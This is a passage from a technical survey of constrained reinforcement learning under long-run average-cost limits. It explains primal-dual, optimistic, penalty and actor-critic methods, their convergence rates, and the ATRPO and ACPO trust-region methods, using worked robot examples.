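Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, object to safety guarantees of this kind because slack in one episode can cancel excess cost in another. In their example, a method violates the limit in every second episode and still has a total violation of zero. A robot that learns in the real world cannot make up for a crash in one episode by driving very carefully in the next.

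Averaging also causes problems after training. The usual theoretical answer is a *mixture policy*, which draws one of the training policies at random. If a manufacturer draws once for each of 700 robots, about 100 of them will always walk fast, at four times the allowed wear, even though the fleet meets the limit on average. Combining the policies into one is easy for two gaits but hard for neural networks. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that averaging the networks' parameters does not average their policies, and storing every network from training is impractical.

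They propose to keep updating the multiplier after training instead. The policy takes the multiplier as an extra input, learns how to act for every value of it, and changes its behaviour as the multiplier rises and falls. They prove that every run meets the long-run limits with probability 1 if some policy can meet them with room to spare, the trained policy is optimal for each multiplier value, and the cost estimates are unbiased. The average reward is below the optimum by at most an amount proportional to η. In a test that required the agent to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

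An ordinary primal-dual method switches policies more slowly because it has to relearn the policy whenever the multiplier changes. In the three-location example, the multiplier passed its threshold after about 382,000 training runs, but the policy switched only after about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing during this delay, which made the temporary violation larger.

### Damping the oscillation

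If the final policy has to meet the limit by itself, training needs *last-iterate convergence*, meaning that the latest policy approaches the best allowed one. Müller and colleagues achieve this for problems with finite episodes and finitely many states by adding a bonus for randomness in the policy (entropy) and a quadratic term in the multiplier λ to the Lagrangian. With the entropy bonus, the best policy shifts gradually from fast to slow as λ rises, so at some λ the one-in-seven mix is the single best policy. The added terms change the solution slightly, by an amount that depends on their weight. *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2026) uses the same two kinds of term to obtain a last-iterate guarantee for parameterised policies.

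Another remedy changes the updates. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain the oscillation with a simplified problem, whose one-dimensional version is easy to follow. Let x be how far the policy's use of costly actions is above the right level, and y how far the multiplier is below its right level. A low multiplier increases x, and a positive x raises the multiplier and so reduces y:

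x_new = x + α·y

y_new = y − α·x

where α is the step size. Squaring and adding gives x_new² + y_new² = (1 + α²)(x² + y²), so the pair spirals away from the solution at (0, 0).

An *optimistic* update replaces the current value y with 2y − y_previous, an estimate of the next value, and does the same for x. With α = 0.3, the distance from the solution grows by about 4% per step under the plain updates and eventually shrinks by about 5% per step under the optimistic ones. In the simplified problem, the optimistic updates converge only if α is below about 0.58.

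The full method of Li and colleagues keeps a predicted and an actual version of both the policy and the multiplier. Each round has four steps:

1. Predict the next policy, using the last predicted multiplier.
2. Predict the next multiplier, using the cost of the last predicted policy.
3. Update the actual policy, using the new predicted multiplier.
4. Update the actual multiplier, using the cost of the new predicted policy.

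One test of the optimistic primal-dual method uses a toy version of language model tuning with one prompt and two responses. Response A has a reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and response B has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0.3. The average safety score must be at least 0, so the policy can choose A at most 30% of the time. The objective also subtracts 0.05 times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from those of the reference model. The reference model already chooses A 30% of the time, and the best policy does the same, with a multiplier of 1. With step sizes of 0.6, the plain primal-dual method kept oscillating, while the optimistic one converged.

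The KL term damps the oscillation a little, and a linear approximation near the solution suggests that the plain method would converge with step sizes below about 0.24 if it updated both variables at once. The example therefore shows only that the optimistic method tolerates larger steps.

Li and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to the exact solution if the optimisation covers all policies, the Slater condition holds, the scores are bounded and the reference model gives every response some minimum probability. For parameterised policies, such as neural networks, they prove only that it converges to a neighbourhood of the best such policy. The neighbourhood's size depends on errors in the policy updates and on the minimum probability, which is extremely small for long responses.

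Engineers often apply optimism to the multiplier alone. If the excess cost falls from 0.2 in one round to 0.1 in the next, the plain update raises the multiplier in proportion to 0.1. The optimistic update uses 2 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0 and leaves the multiplier unchanged. In *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain that this correction keeps the multiplier from overshooting. They prove that it is equivalent to adding a quadratic penalty on the violation, as in the older *augmented Lagrangian method*. For the two-gait robot at λ = 8/7, where all mixtures tie, this penalty favours the one that exactly meets the limit. The equivalence is exact for equality constraints. For "at most" constraints, they prove that both methods converge to the same solutions. The equivalence also requires exactly one ordinary gradient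 step on the policy per multiplier update.

### Large fixed penalties and switching rules

A fixed weight can work if the penalty applies only to the excess over the limit:

J_r(π) − w · max(0, J_c(π) − b)

The two-gait robot then incurs no penalty until it walks fast more than one time in seven. Beyond that point, each extra unit of fast walking adds 0.4 to the reward and 0.35w to the penalty, so any weight w above 8/7 selects the best allowed policy. The weight must exceed the right multiplier, and the Slater condition gives a value that is large enough. Ramirez and colleagues exclude classical penalty methods of this kind from their criticism of fixed weights.

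The excess depends on the average over the whole run, so no reward for a single step can express it, and a standard algorithm cannot optimise it without changes. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalises runs that exceed the limit. If the penalty weight is above a threshold that depends on the problem, every best policy for the penalised problem meets the limit on expected total cost. With an infinite weight, every run has to meet the limit. The method does not carry over directly to a long-run average, because the total cost can grow without bound in an endless run.

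*Primal-only* methods use no multiplier. In one such method, CRPO, each update improves the reward if the policy currently meets all limits and otherwise reduces a cost that exceeds its limit. If the two-gait robot changes its share of fast steps by 0.01 at a time, this rule keeps the share close to one in seven. CRPO doesn't require strong duality, but its cost estimates must be accurate enough to tell whether the policy meets each limit. Small violations also continue unless the designer tightens the limit slightly.

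The case for these methods is strongest when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the policy must meet the limit under the worst plausible ones. Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs*, explain that the achievable shares of time under worst-case conditions need not form a convex set, so strong duality can fail even if the Slater condition holds. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the duality gap is positive but becomes zero when the uncertainty is removed.

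In the problem that Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues study, the main objective is also a cost, J₀, and the policy minimises

max( J₀/K, largest excess over any limit + ζ )

where K is a fixed constant and ζ is a safety margin. If K is large, the first term is small and any substantial violation determines the update. But K still acts like a penalty weight. With J₀ = 0.5 and K = 50, the first term is 0.01, so the method ignores an excess below 0.01 unless ζ makes up the difference. Their guarantees assume ergodicity for every policy under every plausible set of transition probabilities. They do not require the Slater condition, although the method needs fewer samples when there is room to spare.

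## Learning under a long-run limit when the environment is unknown

A primal-dual method uses the current policy's average cost to update the multiplier, and the effect of each action on later reward and cost to improve the policy. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the learner has to estimate these quantities from experience, often from a single run without resets.

Xu, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) give an *actor-critic* method for this setting in *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm*. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate of how much better or worse than average the future is from a given state.

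### One round of training

The method uses one critic for reward and one for cost, V_r and V_c. Each is a weighted sum of features of the state. Training consists of many rounds, and each round has four stages:

1. **Estimate the averages and fit the critics.** The learner runs the current policy and keeps running estimates η_r and η_c of its average reward and cost. When the robot moves from state s to s′ at cost c, the learner moves η_c towards c and computes the error e = c − η_c + V_c(s′) − V_c(s). It then changes the critic's weights so that V_c(s) moves in the direction of e. Rewards work the same way.
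2. **Compute the natural gradients.** The learner finds the parameter changes w_r and w_c that would raise average reward and average cost fastest, after correcting for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities.
3. **Update the policy.** With step size α, the policy parameters θ become θ + α(w_r − λ·w_c).
4. **Update the multiplier.** With step size β, λ becomes λ + β(η_c − b), kept between 0 and a cap that depends on the Slater condition.

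The next round starts in whatever state this one ended in.

For example, if the warehouse robot always drives fast, its average cost is 0.2, and the correct critic values are −0.4 for a cool motor and 1.6 for a hot one. If it drives slowly for one step, the motor stays cool and e = 0 − 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.4 = −0.2, so one slow step reduces cost by 0.2 units in the long run. The same calculation for reward gives 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. A slow step therefore changes the penalised total by 0.2λ − 0.3, which is positive only if λ is above 1.5. The correct multiplier is 1.5 because, in the linear program for this robot, allowing 0.01 more overheating raises the reward by 0.015.

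The natural gradient prevents learning from stalling. Suppose the probability q of driving fast when the motor is cool is a logistic function of one parameter. The ordinary gradient is then proportional to q(1 − q), which is only 0.0099 at q = 0.99, so a robot that almost always drives fast would barely change how often it does so, even if λ were far above 1.5. The natural gradient divides by the *Fisher information*, which measures how much the parameters affect the action probabilities. Here it contains the same factor q(1 − q), which cancels and leaves the difference in value between driving fast and driving slowly.

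For a policy with many parameters, the Fisher information is a large matrix F. Inverting it is expensive, so Xu and colleagues start from w = 0 and repeat

w ← w − step size × (F·w − g)

with estimates of F and of the ordinary gradient g. The updates stop changing w when F·w = g, which is the natural gradient.

If the multiplier's step size β is too small, the multiplier responds slowly to violations, and if it is too large, the policy updates become noisy. Xu and colleagues get their best rate when the number of rounds grows almost in proportion to the total number of steps T, which keeps the length of each round nearly constant. Because the rounds are short, the estimates must be free of large systematic errors after only a few steps.

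### Why one unbroken run gives poor estimates

Neighbouring steps of a run are correlated. If the robot's motor is hot now, it is hot at the next step with probability 0.6, three times the long-run share of 0.2. An average over 1,000 steps is therefore only as accurate as an average of about 333 independent observations. If the motor overheated and recovered fifty times more slowly, with probabilities of 0.002 and 0.008 per step, it would still be hot on 20% of steps in the long run, but an average over 1,000 steps would be only as accurate as an average of five or six independent observations.

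The starting state also distorts the estimate. From a cool start, the ordinary robot's expected average cost over ten steps is 0.16 instead of 0.2. For the slower motor it is 0.009, and a learner that used this estimate would lower the multiplier when it should raise it.

The usual measure of how long this distortion lasts is the *mixing time*, the smallest number of steps after which, from every starting state, the probability of being in any set of states is within 1/4 of its stationary value. The mixing time is 2 steps for the ordinary motor and 116 for the slower one. Convergence proofs use the longest mixing time of any policy the learner might try.

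A learner that knows the mixing time can work around the correlation. Satheesh and colleagues describe earlier methods for neural critics that used one step per mixing time and discarded the rest. With a mixing time of 116, these methods would discard more than 99% of the data. They also require knowing the mixing time, which depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

### Multi-level Monte Carlo

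*Multi-level Monte Carlo* gives an estimate with the small systematic error, or bias, of a long average, while usually taking only a few steps. To estimate the average cost with a cap of 1,024 steps, the learner does the following:

1. Toss a fair coin until it shows heads, and let Q be the number of tosses.
2. Run the policy for 2^Q steps if this is at most 1,024, and otherwise for a single step.
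3. Let A_j be the average cost over the first 2^j steps. The estimate is A₀ + 2^Q · (A_Q − A_{Q−1}), or just A₀ if 2^Q is above the cap.

The coin shows heads for the first time on toss q with probability 2^(−q), which cancels the factor 2^q. The expected estimate is therefore the expectation of

A₀ + (A₁ − A₀) + (A₂ − A₁) + … + (A₁₀ − A₉) = A₁₀

which is the average over 1,024 steps. The same cancellation gives the expected number of steps. Each of the ten possible lengths contributes 2^(−q) × 2^q = 1 step, for a total of about 10.

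The corrected estimate has a much larger variance, because the correction equals the total cost in the second half of the stretch minus the total cost in the first half, and this difference can be large by chance. The estimates for the robot that always drives fast compare as follows, with standard deviations for a run that starts in the stationary distribution.

| Estimate of the average cost (true value 0.2) | Steps used, on average | Expected value from a cool start | Standard deviation |
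|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over 10 steps | 10 | 0.160 | 0.20 |
| Multi-level estimate, cap 1,024 | 10 | 0.1996 | 1.9 |
| Plain average over 1,024 steps | 1,024 | 0.1996 | 0.02 |

About one in a thousand multi-level estimates uses all 1,024 steps. These estimates have a typical error of about 22, more than a hundred times the quantity being estimated. In *Regret Analysis of Unichain Average Reward Constrained MDPs with General Parameterization*, Satheesh and Aggarwal (2026) prove a bound on the variance of the error, and this bound grows with the logarithm of the maximum number of steps.

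Averaging 100 multi-level estimates takes about 1,000 steps and leaves a standard deviation of 0.19 if we treat the estimates as independent. A plain average over the same steps would be eight or nine times more accurate, so multi-level Monte Carlo is a poor way to measure the cost of one fixed policy. Its advantage is in learning through many small updates, where random errors partly cancel but a consistent bias does not. It keeps the bias of each update small, and the learner doesn't have to choose the length of each stretch to suit the mixing time.

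This only partly removes the need to know the mixing time. Xu and colleagues get their best rate by setting the number of estimates per round in proportion to the square of the mixing time. If the mixing time is unknown, they use T^ε estimates for some small ε. Their bound on the average violation then shrinks as T^(−(1/2 − ε)) rather than T^(−1/2), and it applies only if T is at least the mixing time to the power 2/ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a mixing time of 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10²⁰ steps. Raising ε to 0.25 reduces this to 10⁸ steps but slows the rate to T^(−1/4).

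### Which environments the proofs cover

In an *ergodic* environment, every policy eventually reaches every state. An example is a floor so slippery that, whatever action a cleaning robot takes, it may stay where it is or slide onto any neighbouring square.

A *unichain* environment also allows transient states and fixed cycles. For example, a factory robot might start in its shipping crate, calibrate its arm, join the production line and never return to the crate.

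In a *weakly communicating* environment, an agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that are transient under every policy. A policy doesn't have to visit all of these reachable states. For example, a cleaning robot in a two-storey building with a lift can reach both floors, but it can also stay on one floor forever.

With a limit, there may also be no best policy in this case. Suppose the robot starts downstairs, where each step has a reward of 0.5 and no cost. Each step upstairs has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and steps in the lift have neither reward nor cost. The limit on average cost is 0.5. Spending half its time on each floor would give the robot an average reward of 0.75, but every lift ride lowers the average. Riding less often brings the average closer to 0.75, but a robot that never rides stays downstairs and earns 0.5, so no fixed policy reaches 0.75. Yu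 and colleagues, in their work on state augmentation, therefore assume that a best fixed policy exists and that its average reward and cost do not depend on the starting state.

### What the actor-critic proofs guarantee

Learning theorists usually measure lost reward as *regret*, the total shortfall against the best allowed policy over T steps. If regret grows as √T, the average shortfall per step shrinks as T^(−1/2). No learner can guarantee a better rate for reward, even in an ordinary MDP with no long-run limit.

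In 2024, Bai and colleagues proved a rate of T^(−1/5) for both reward and violation. Their proof covers parameterised policies in ergodic environments, and their method requires the mixing time. Xu and colleagues improve the rate to T^(−1/2) under the same conditions. Their full bound on the average violation has the form

√ε_policy + √ε_critic + 1/√T

apart from constants and logarithms. The term ε_policy measures how badly the policy class can represent the improvements that the natural gradient aims for, and ε_critic is the largest mean squared error that the best-fitting critic has under any policy. Neither shrinks with more data. If ε_critic is 0.0025, its square root is 0.05, and a learner with a limit of 0.1 could keep an average cost of 0.15 forever without contradicting the theorem.

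Xu and colleagues expect both errors to be negligible with rich policies and well-chosen features. But the theorem also requires that the Fisher information never gets close to zero. In the warehouse example, this information is proportional to q(1 − q), so the learner would have to rule out policies that almost always drive fast or almost always drive slowly.

#### Transient states and burn-in

Satheesh and Aggarwal extend the T^(−1/2) rate to unichain environments. In these environments, the set of transient states can change with every policy update, and data from a transient state can spoil the critic's fit. Each round therefore begins with a *burn-in*, a series of steps that the learner leaves out of its estimates.

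The required burn-in length follows from Markov's inequality. Let C_hit be the expected time to reach the recurrent set from the worst starting state under the worst policy. The probability that the robot is still outside the recurrent set after 2·C_hit steps is at most 1/2. Every further 2·C_hit steps at least halve this probability, so after B steps it is at most about 2^(−B/(2·C_hit)). If the factory robot takes 50 steps on average to get out of its crate and calibrate its arm, the chance that it is not yet on the line after 1,000 steps of burn-in is at most one in a thousand.

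The proof requires B to be greater than 4·C_hit·log₂(T). Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025) had used a burn-in of order √T for problems without a limit, which would take too many steps when repeated in many short rounds. However, the new burn-in is shorter than √T only in very long runs. With C_hit = 50 and a million steps, it is about 4,000 steps per round, while √T is 1,000. The designer also needs an upper bound on C_hit to choose B.

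The part of the bound that shrinks has a large constant, C_tar² · (C_hit + C_tar), where C_tar is the expected time to reach a state drawn at random from the stationary distribution. If a policy has n recurrent states, C_tar is at least (n − 1)/2. With 1,000 recurrent states, the constant is at least 1.2 × 10⁸, and the constant divided by √T falls below 0.1 only after about 10¹⁸ steps. Parameterised policies are meant for problems with far more than 1,000 states.

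#### Neural critics

A critic that is a weighted sum of features depends on someone choosing good features. Satheesh and colleagues replace this critic with a multi-layer neural network and prove a rate of T^(−1/4), again in an ergodic environment. They presented the result at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026.

For their proof, Satheesh and colleagues keep the network's weights close to their random starting values, where its output is almost a linear function of the weights. The projection that keeps them there also causes the slower rate. The proof for a linear critic can use the critic's bias, which multi-level Monte Carlo keeps small, but with the projection it has to use the critic's mean squared error, which includes the variance. They regard closing this gap as an open problem.

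The bound has an extra term that shrinks as m^(−1/4), where m is the number of units in each layer. For this term to shrink as fast as T^(−1/4), m has to grow in proportion to T. A run of a million steps would then need layers of about a million units, with 10¹² weights between each pair of neighbouring layers. Practical networks are much narrower and move far from their starting weights, so the theorem does not describe how they learn.

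### Learning from a simulator

Wei and colleagues avoid correlated data by assuming a simulator in which the learner can try any action in any state. They estimate the transition probabilities from these samples and solve the estimated problem with a primal-dual method. The question is then how many samples the learner needs for a given accuracy, which is called the *sample complexity*.

Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, H the bias span, B the limit on the expected time in transient states, and δ the room to spare in the Slater condition. If both the reward and the constraint may be off by ε, the number of samples grows as

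S·A·(B + H)/ε²

If the returned policy has to meet the limit exactly, it grows as

S·A·(B + H)/(ε²δ²)

With δ = 0.05, exact compliance takes 400 times as many samples. This is because an estimated model has errors, so the learner has to aim for a slightly tighter limit. Tightening the limit by some amount can reduce the reward by up to 1/δ times that amount. To lose no more than ε, the learner can tighten the limit by only about εδ, so it has to estimate the cost to that accuracy, and the number of samples this takes grows as 1/(εδ)². Wei and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the factor 1/δ² in general.

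Training in a simulator avoids overheating a real robot. But the guarantee applies to the simulated environment, and any difference from the real one can break the limit. The computation is also infeasible in the form the proof uses. With ε = 0.05 and B = H = 300, it takes more than 10¹⁸ rounds, each of which requires solving an MDP.

The method returns a mixture policy, so even exact compliance holds only on average over the policies in the mixture.

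### Keeping a running total of violation

In weakly communicating environments, changing the multiplier makes learning harder because the penalised reward changes too, and the learner's earlier estimates of future value no longer match it. Yu, Baek and Lee's primal-dual method keeps the multiplier fixed for stretches of L steps. This adds a total error that can grow as √(LT), which is faster than √T when L grows with T. Chen, Jain and Luo (2022) had achieved √T growth for problems with finitely many states and actions, but only by solving a planning problem for which no efficient method is known.

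Yu and colleagues remove the multiplier and add the running total of violation to the state. The total z starts at 0 and changes by c − b at each step. For the warehouse robot with a limit of 0.1, an overheated step adds 0.9 and any other step subtracts 0.1. The learner then maximises a new reward,

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where z′ is the total after the step and Φ is a *Huber potential*:

- Φ(z) = 0 if z ≤ 0
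- Φ(z) = Λz²/(2W) if 0 < z ≤ W
- Φ(z) = Λ(z − W/2) if z > W

with W = √T and Λ = 2/δ. The slope of Φ is the penalty for one more unit of violation, so it does the work of the multiplier. It is zero while the total is negative, rises steadily to Λ as the total approaches W, and stays there.

If T = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, then W = 100 and Λ = 20. The slope is z/5 for totals z between 0 and 100, and it reaches the right multiplier of 1.5 at z = 7.5. Roughly, a robot that planned perfectly would drive fast when the total is below 7.5 and slowly when it is above. A final total of 7.5 over 10,000 steps is an average violation of 0.00075.

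Over a run, the new rewards sum to the total original reward minus Φ at the final value of z, because the intermediate potentials cancel in pairs. Good performance on the new reward limits the violation because, beyond W, each extra unit of violation adds 2/δ to Φ but at most about 1/δ to the total original reward. A plain quadratic potential would also penalize violation, but its slope grows without limit, and the proof requires each step's reward to stay bounded. The same requirement rules out the infinite penalty that some methods use to make every run meet the limit.

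The learner can compute the new state variable, z, from the known cost function, so it has nothing extra to learn. It counts transitions between the original states as before. It then plans √T steps at a time, adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, and caps the difference in estimated value between states. Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, both regret and total violation grow no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors.

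The method applies only to problems small enough to list every state and action. The number of arithmetic operations grows as S²A·T^(5/2), which is about 8 × 10¹⁵ for the two-state warehouse robot over a million steps. The method also needs δ and the bias spans of the best policy as inputs.

### The rates compared

The table gives the part of each bound on the average violation that shrinks with data, apart from constants and logarithms.

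| Result | Environment | Average violation after T steps | Extra data for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Ergodic, mixing time known | T^(−1/5) | 100,000 times |
| Xu and colleagues | Ergodic, mixing time known | T^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| Xu and colleagues, ε = 0.1 | Ergodic, mixing time unknown | T^(−0.4) | 316 times |
| Satheesh and Aggarwal | Unichain | T^(−1/2) | 100 times |
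| Satheesh and colleagues | Ergodic, neural critic | T^(−1/4) | 10,000 times |
| Wei and colleagues, violation up to ε allowed | Any finite one, with a simulator | (number of samples)^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| Yu and colleagues | Weakly communicating, finite | T^(−1/2) | 100 times |

Suppose a robot takes ten steps per second and its average violation is 0.1 after a million steps, or 28 hours. Cutting this to 0.01 takes 116 days if the average violation shrinks as T^(−1/2), 32 years if it shrinks as T^(−1/4), and more than 300 years if it shrinks as T^(−1/5). These are worst-case rates, and a method may learn much faster on a particular problem.

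These methods have had little experimental testing. The main texts of Xu and colleagues, Satheesh and Aggarwal, and Satheesh and colleagues are theoretical. Yu and colleagues test their method on one small artificial problem, a chain of states in which the policy with the most reward breaks the limit. They compare it with three earlier algorithms and a random policy, over ten runs of 32,000 steps each. Average regret and violation shrank with their method, and both were lower than with Yu, Baek and Lee's. One of the other algorithms earned more than the best allowed policy, but only because it kept breaking the limit. The new method was also less sensitive to the size of the exploration bonus. These results support the theory on a problem that satisfies its assumptions, but they aren't evidence about robots with cameras and neural networks.

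### How safe steps cancel unsafe ones

A bound on total violation still allows a lot of harm during learning. With T equal to a million, √T is 1,000. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the warehouse robot could overheat for its first 1,100 steps without exceeding the bound.

The bounds also cover different quantities. Yu and colleagues add up the costs that the learner incurs. Xu and colleagues, like Satheesh and Aggarwal, add up the long-run average costs of the policies that the learner uses. In a unichain environment, this second sum leaves out harm in transient states, including anything the factory robot hits during burn-in. The bounds on it are also on expected values, so runs with little violation can offset runs with a lot.

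All these totals are signed, so they allow the cancellation that Müller and colleagues criticise. If the warehouse robot drives slowly for 500 steps, its running total falls to −50. It can then drive fast at every step for about 500 steps, overheating at twice the allowed rate, before the Huber potential applies any penalty.

A stricter measure counts only the excess:

sum over rounds of max(0, J_c(policy in that round) − b)

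The two-gait robot from the previous section settles into a cycle of one fast round, 0.3 above the limit, and six slow rounds, each 0.05 below it. After 700 rounds the signed total is at most 1.4, while the strict total is about 31 and grows by 0.3 with every cycle. Müller and colleagues prove that, in problems with finite episodes and finitely many states, a learner can make the average of such a strict total shrink towards zero.

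The strict measure needs to use each policy's average cost. If we applied it to single steps, every overheated step would count as 0.9 and cool steps would not offset it. Even the best allowed policy, which overheats on 10% of steps, would then add an average of 0.09 per step forever.

But nobody can observe a policy's long-run average directly. An operator could instead check the average over windows of 1,000 steps, but that average varies by chance. Under the best allowed policy, whose long-run average is exactly at the limit of 0.1, the window averages have a standard deviation of about 0.018, and about half of them exceed the limit. The operator has to allow some tolerance, use longer windows or have the robot aim for a tighter limit.

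## Robot control

Most lists of uses for average-reward constrained learning include robots, and a long-run average is the right measure for some of their limits. Joint wear and electricity costs add up over months, and no single step matters much, so an owner can sensibly limit the average wear and electricity cost per step.

A battery has to last until the next charge, so its power limit has to apply to each charge separately. Suppose it holds 500 watt-hours and has to last four hours, which allows an average draw of 125 watts. A robot that draws 250 watts during one charge and almost nothing during the next averages about 125 watts over the long run, but its first battery is empty after two hours. Motor heat builds up within minutes, so it needs an even shorter averaging window.

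The harm a fall does depends on the robot. A small four-legged robot that gets up again loses only time, so its owner may care about the number of falls per hour. A heavy humanoid that works among people could injure someone in a single fall.

An average is the wrong measure for a joint turning past its mechanical stop or a collision injuring someone. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026) describes a bicycle robot that drives, balances and jumps, and states the robot's hardware limits as conditions on every step. *ECO* (2026), on humanoid walking, distinguishes limits on a cost summed over an episode from limits on the mean of a variable, and recommends limits on the sum for energy use over a period.

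### How ATRPO limits each update

A critic trained under one policy predicts the future under that policy. If an update changes the policy a lot, the robot visits different states and the predictions may be wrong. *Trust-region* methods therefore limit how much each update can change the action probabilities. The best known is trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which uses discounted reward. In 2021 Zhang and Ross adapted it to long-run average reward and named the result ATRPO.

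Their starting point is the *advantage* A(s, a), which is the long-run effect of taking action a once in state s and then going back to the current policy. For the warehouse robot that always drives fast, one slow step has a cost advantage of −0.2, as the previous section found. For any new policy π′,

J_c(π′) − J_c(π) = average of A_c(s, a) over the states and actions of π′

This is exact, but the learner has not run π′ yet, so it doesn't know which states π′ visits. Trust-region methods use the states the old policy visits instead. Suppose that when its motor is cool, the robot switches to driving fast only half the time. Under the old policy the motor is cool on 80% of steps, so the predicted change is 0.8 × 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.08, and the predicted average cost is 0.12. The true average cost is 0.111, because the motor is cool on 89% of steps under the new policy.

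The standard discounted theory bounds this error. On the per-step scale, the bound is

2γ/(1 − γ) · ε · D

where D is the average change in the action probabilities and ε is the largest expected advantage of the new policy in any state. Here D is 0.4 and ε is 0.1, so the bound is about 8 with γ = 0.99 and about 80 with γ = 0.999. Costs in this example lie between 0 and 1, so neither number tells the designer anything.

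Zhang and Ross prove a bound that contains no discount factor:

2(κ − 1) · ε · D

Here κ is *Kemeny's constant*, and κ − 1 is C_tar from the previous section, the expected time to reach a randomly drawn state. For the new policy, κ − 1 is about 2.2 and the bound is 0.18, still twenty times the true error of 0.009. For the motor that overheats and recovers fifty times more slowly, κ − 1 is about 111 and the bound is 8.9, which is useless again. Zhang and Ross advise taking smaller steps when the environment mixes slowly.

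ATRPO does not compute κ. In each round, it runs the policy for a fixed number of steps and fits an average-reward critic much like the one in the previous section. It then looks for the policy that maximizes expected advantage while keeping its average KL divergence from the old policy at or below δ, a step size the designer chooses.

The tests had no cost limit and used three simulated robots, Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, which had to run as fast as possible without falling. Each fall during training reduced the reward by 100, and the run then continued from a random starting state. Over ten training runs of 10 million steps each, ATRPO did about as well as TRPO on HalfCheetah and much better on the other two. On Humanoid, its reward was higher than that of TRPO with its best discount factor, by 50% in 1,000-step evaluations and by 913% in 10,000-step evaluations. All ten humanoids trained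 with ATRPO stayed upright for the full 10,000 steps, while half of those trained with TRPO fell within about 450 steps.

These results support average-reward training for continuing tasks, at least in simulation. With a physical robot, though, someone has to pick it up to restart it from a random state.

### How ACPO adds a cost limit

Zhang and Ross noted that their bound also works for average costs. In 2024, Agnihotri and colleagues developed this idea into a full method, average-constrained policy optimization (ACPO). ACPO also draws on constrained policy optimization (CPO), an earlier trust-region method for discounted costs.

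Let x be the change in the policy's parameters, g and a the gradients of average reward and average cost, c the current average cost minus the limit, and H the Fisher information matrix. ACPO approximates the problem near the current policy as

maximise g·x, subject to c + a·x ≤ 0 and ½ x·Hx ≤ δ

One round then goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy, estimate its average reward and cost, and fit a critic for each.
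2. Estimate g, a, H and c from the same data.
3. If some step x meets both conditions, take the best one, which has the form x = (1/λ)·H⁻¹(g − μa). The multiplier μ is the weight on cost, and λ sets the length of the step.
4. If no step meets both conditions, take a recovery step that lowers the cost.
5. Shorten the recovery step by a quarter at a time, up to ten times, until the new policy meets the limit. If none does, keep the old policy.

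ACPO calculates μ afresh in every round instead of adjusting it gradually, so the multiplier does not lag behind the policy.

Recovery is necessary when the policy is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region can bring it back within the limit. If the two-gait robot from earlier walks fast half the time, its average cost is 0.225, which is 0.125 over the limit. With δ = 0.0001, the value used in ACPO's tests, one update can lower the average cost by at most about 0.0025, so the robot needs more than 50 recovery steps.

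The recovery step is

x = −√(2δ) · [t · (cost direction) + (1 − t) · (reward direction)]

where each direction is a natural gradient, scaled so that it would use the whole trust region by itself. With t = 1 the step only reduces cost. With a smaller t it also reduces reward, on the assumption that a policy that earns less does less harm. This is true of the two-gait robot, for which both directions mean less fast walking. A robot that earns part of its reward harmlessly could lose some of that too.

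Another problem is that the shortening rule in step 5, taken literally, would leave the two-gait robot where it is, because no single recovery step gets it under the limit. ACPO's pseudocode requires only that the limit be approximately satisfied, so a working version must either allow some tolerance or accept any step that lowers the cost.

#### A gap in the guarantee

Agnihotri and colleagues prove that if a policy is within the limit, an update can take it over the limit only by a bounded amount. Their proof replaces κ − 1 with a smaller constant, σ. For an environment with two states, σ is the largest value of 1/√(p + q) under any policy, where p and q are the probabilities of leaving each state.

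A small example contradicts the inequality they use. A robot moves between two rooms and can linger, changing rooms with probability 0.01 per step, or hurry, changing rooms with probability 0.99. At first it always lingers, so it spends half its time in each room. If it then hurries on 1% of its steps in the first room, its share of time in the second room rises to 66.4%.

The average change in the action probabilities is 0.005 and σ is 1/√0.02, or about 7.1, so the inequality limits the shift to at most 0.035. If σ is replaced with κ − 1, which can be as high as 50 here, the bound is 0.25 and it holds. Using the constant from Zhang and Ross would repair this part of the proof but weaken the guarantee. ACPO does not compute σ, so its experiments are unaffected.

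### What ACPO's experiments found

Agnihotri and colleagues tested ACPO on four simulated tasks:

- **Gather:** collect green balls for reward and avoid red ones, which count as cost.
- **Circle:** move around a circle without straying too far out.
- **Grid:** control the traffic lights of a 3 × 3 road network, where a light may stay red for at most five seconds at a time.
- **Bottleneck:** steer vehicles through merging traffic without slowing other cars for more than ten seconds.

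A point mass and a four-legged Ant each did the first two tasks, and these four combinations are the only ones of the six that involve robots. The Grid limit also applies to each red phase, but an average cost can only control how often red phases exceed it.

The baselines were CPO, its close variant PCPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO), ATRPO and BVF-PPO, which turns a limit on total cost into limits on individual states. CPO, PCPO and PPO used γ = 0.999 in training. The researchers trained each method five times per task, for 100,000 steps each time. Every 1,000 steps, they measured average reward and cost over ten fresh evaluation runs of 1,000 steps each.

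| Task | ACPO's average reward compared with CPO | Compared with PCPO |
|---|---|---|
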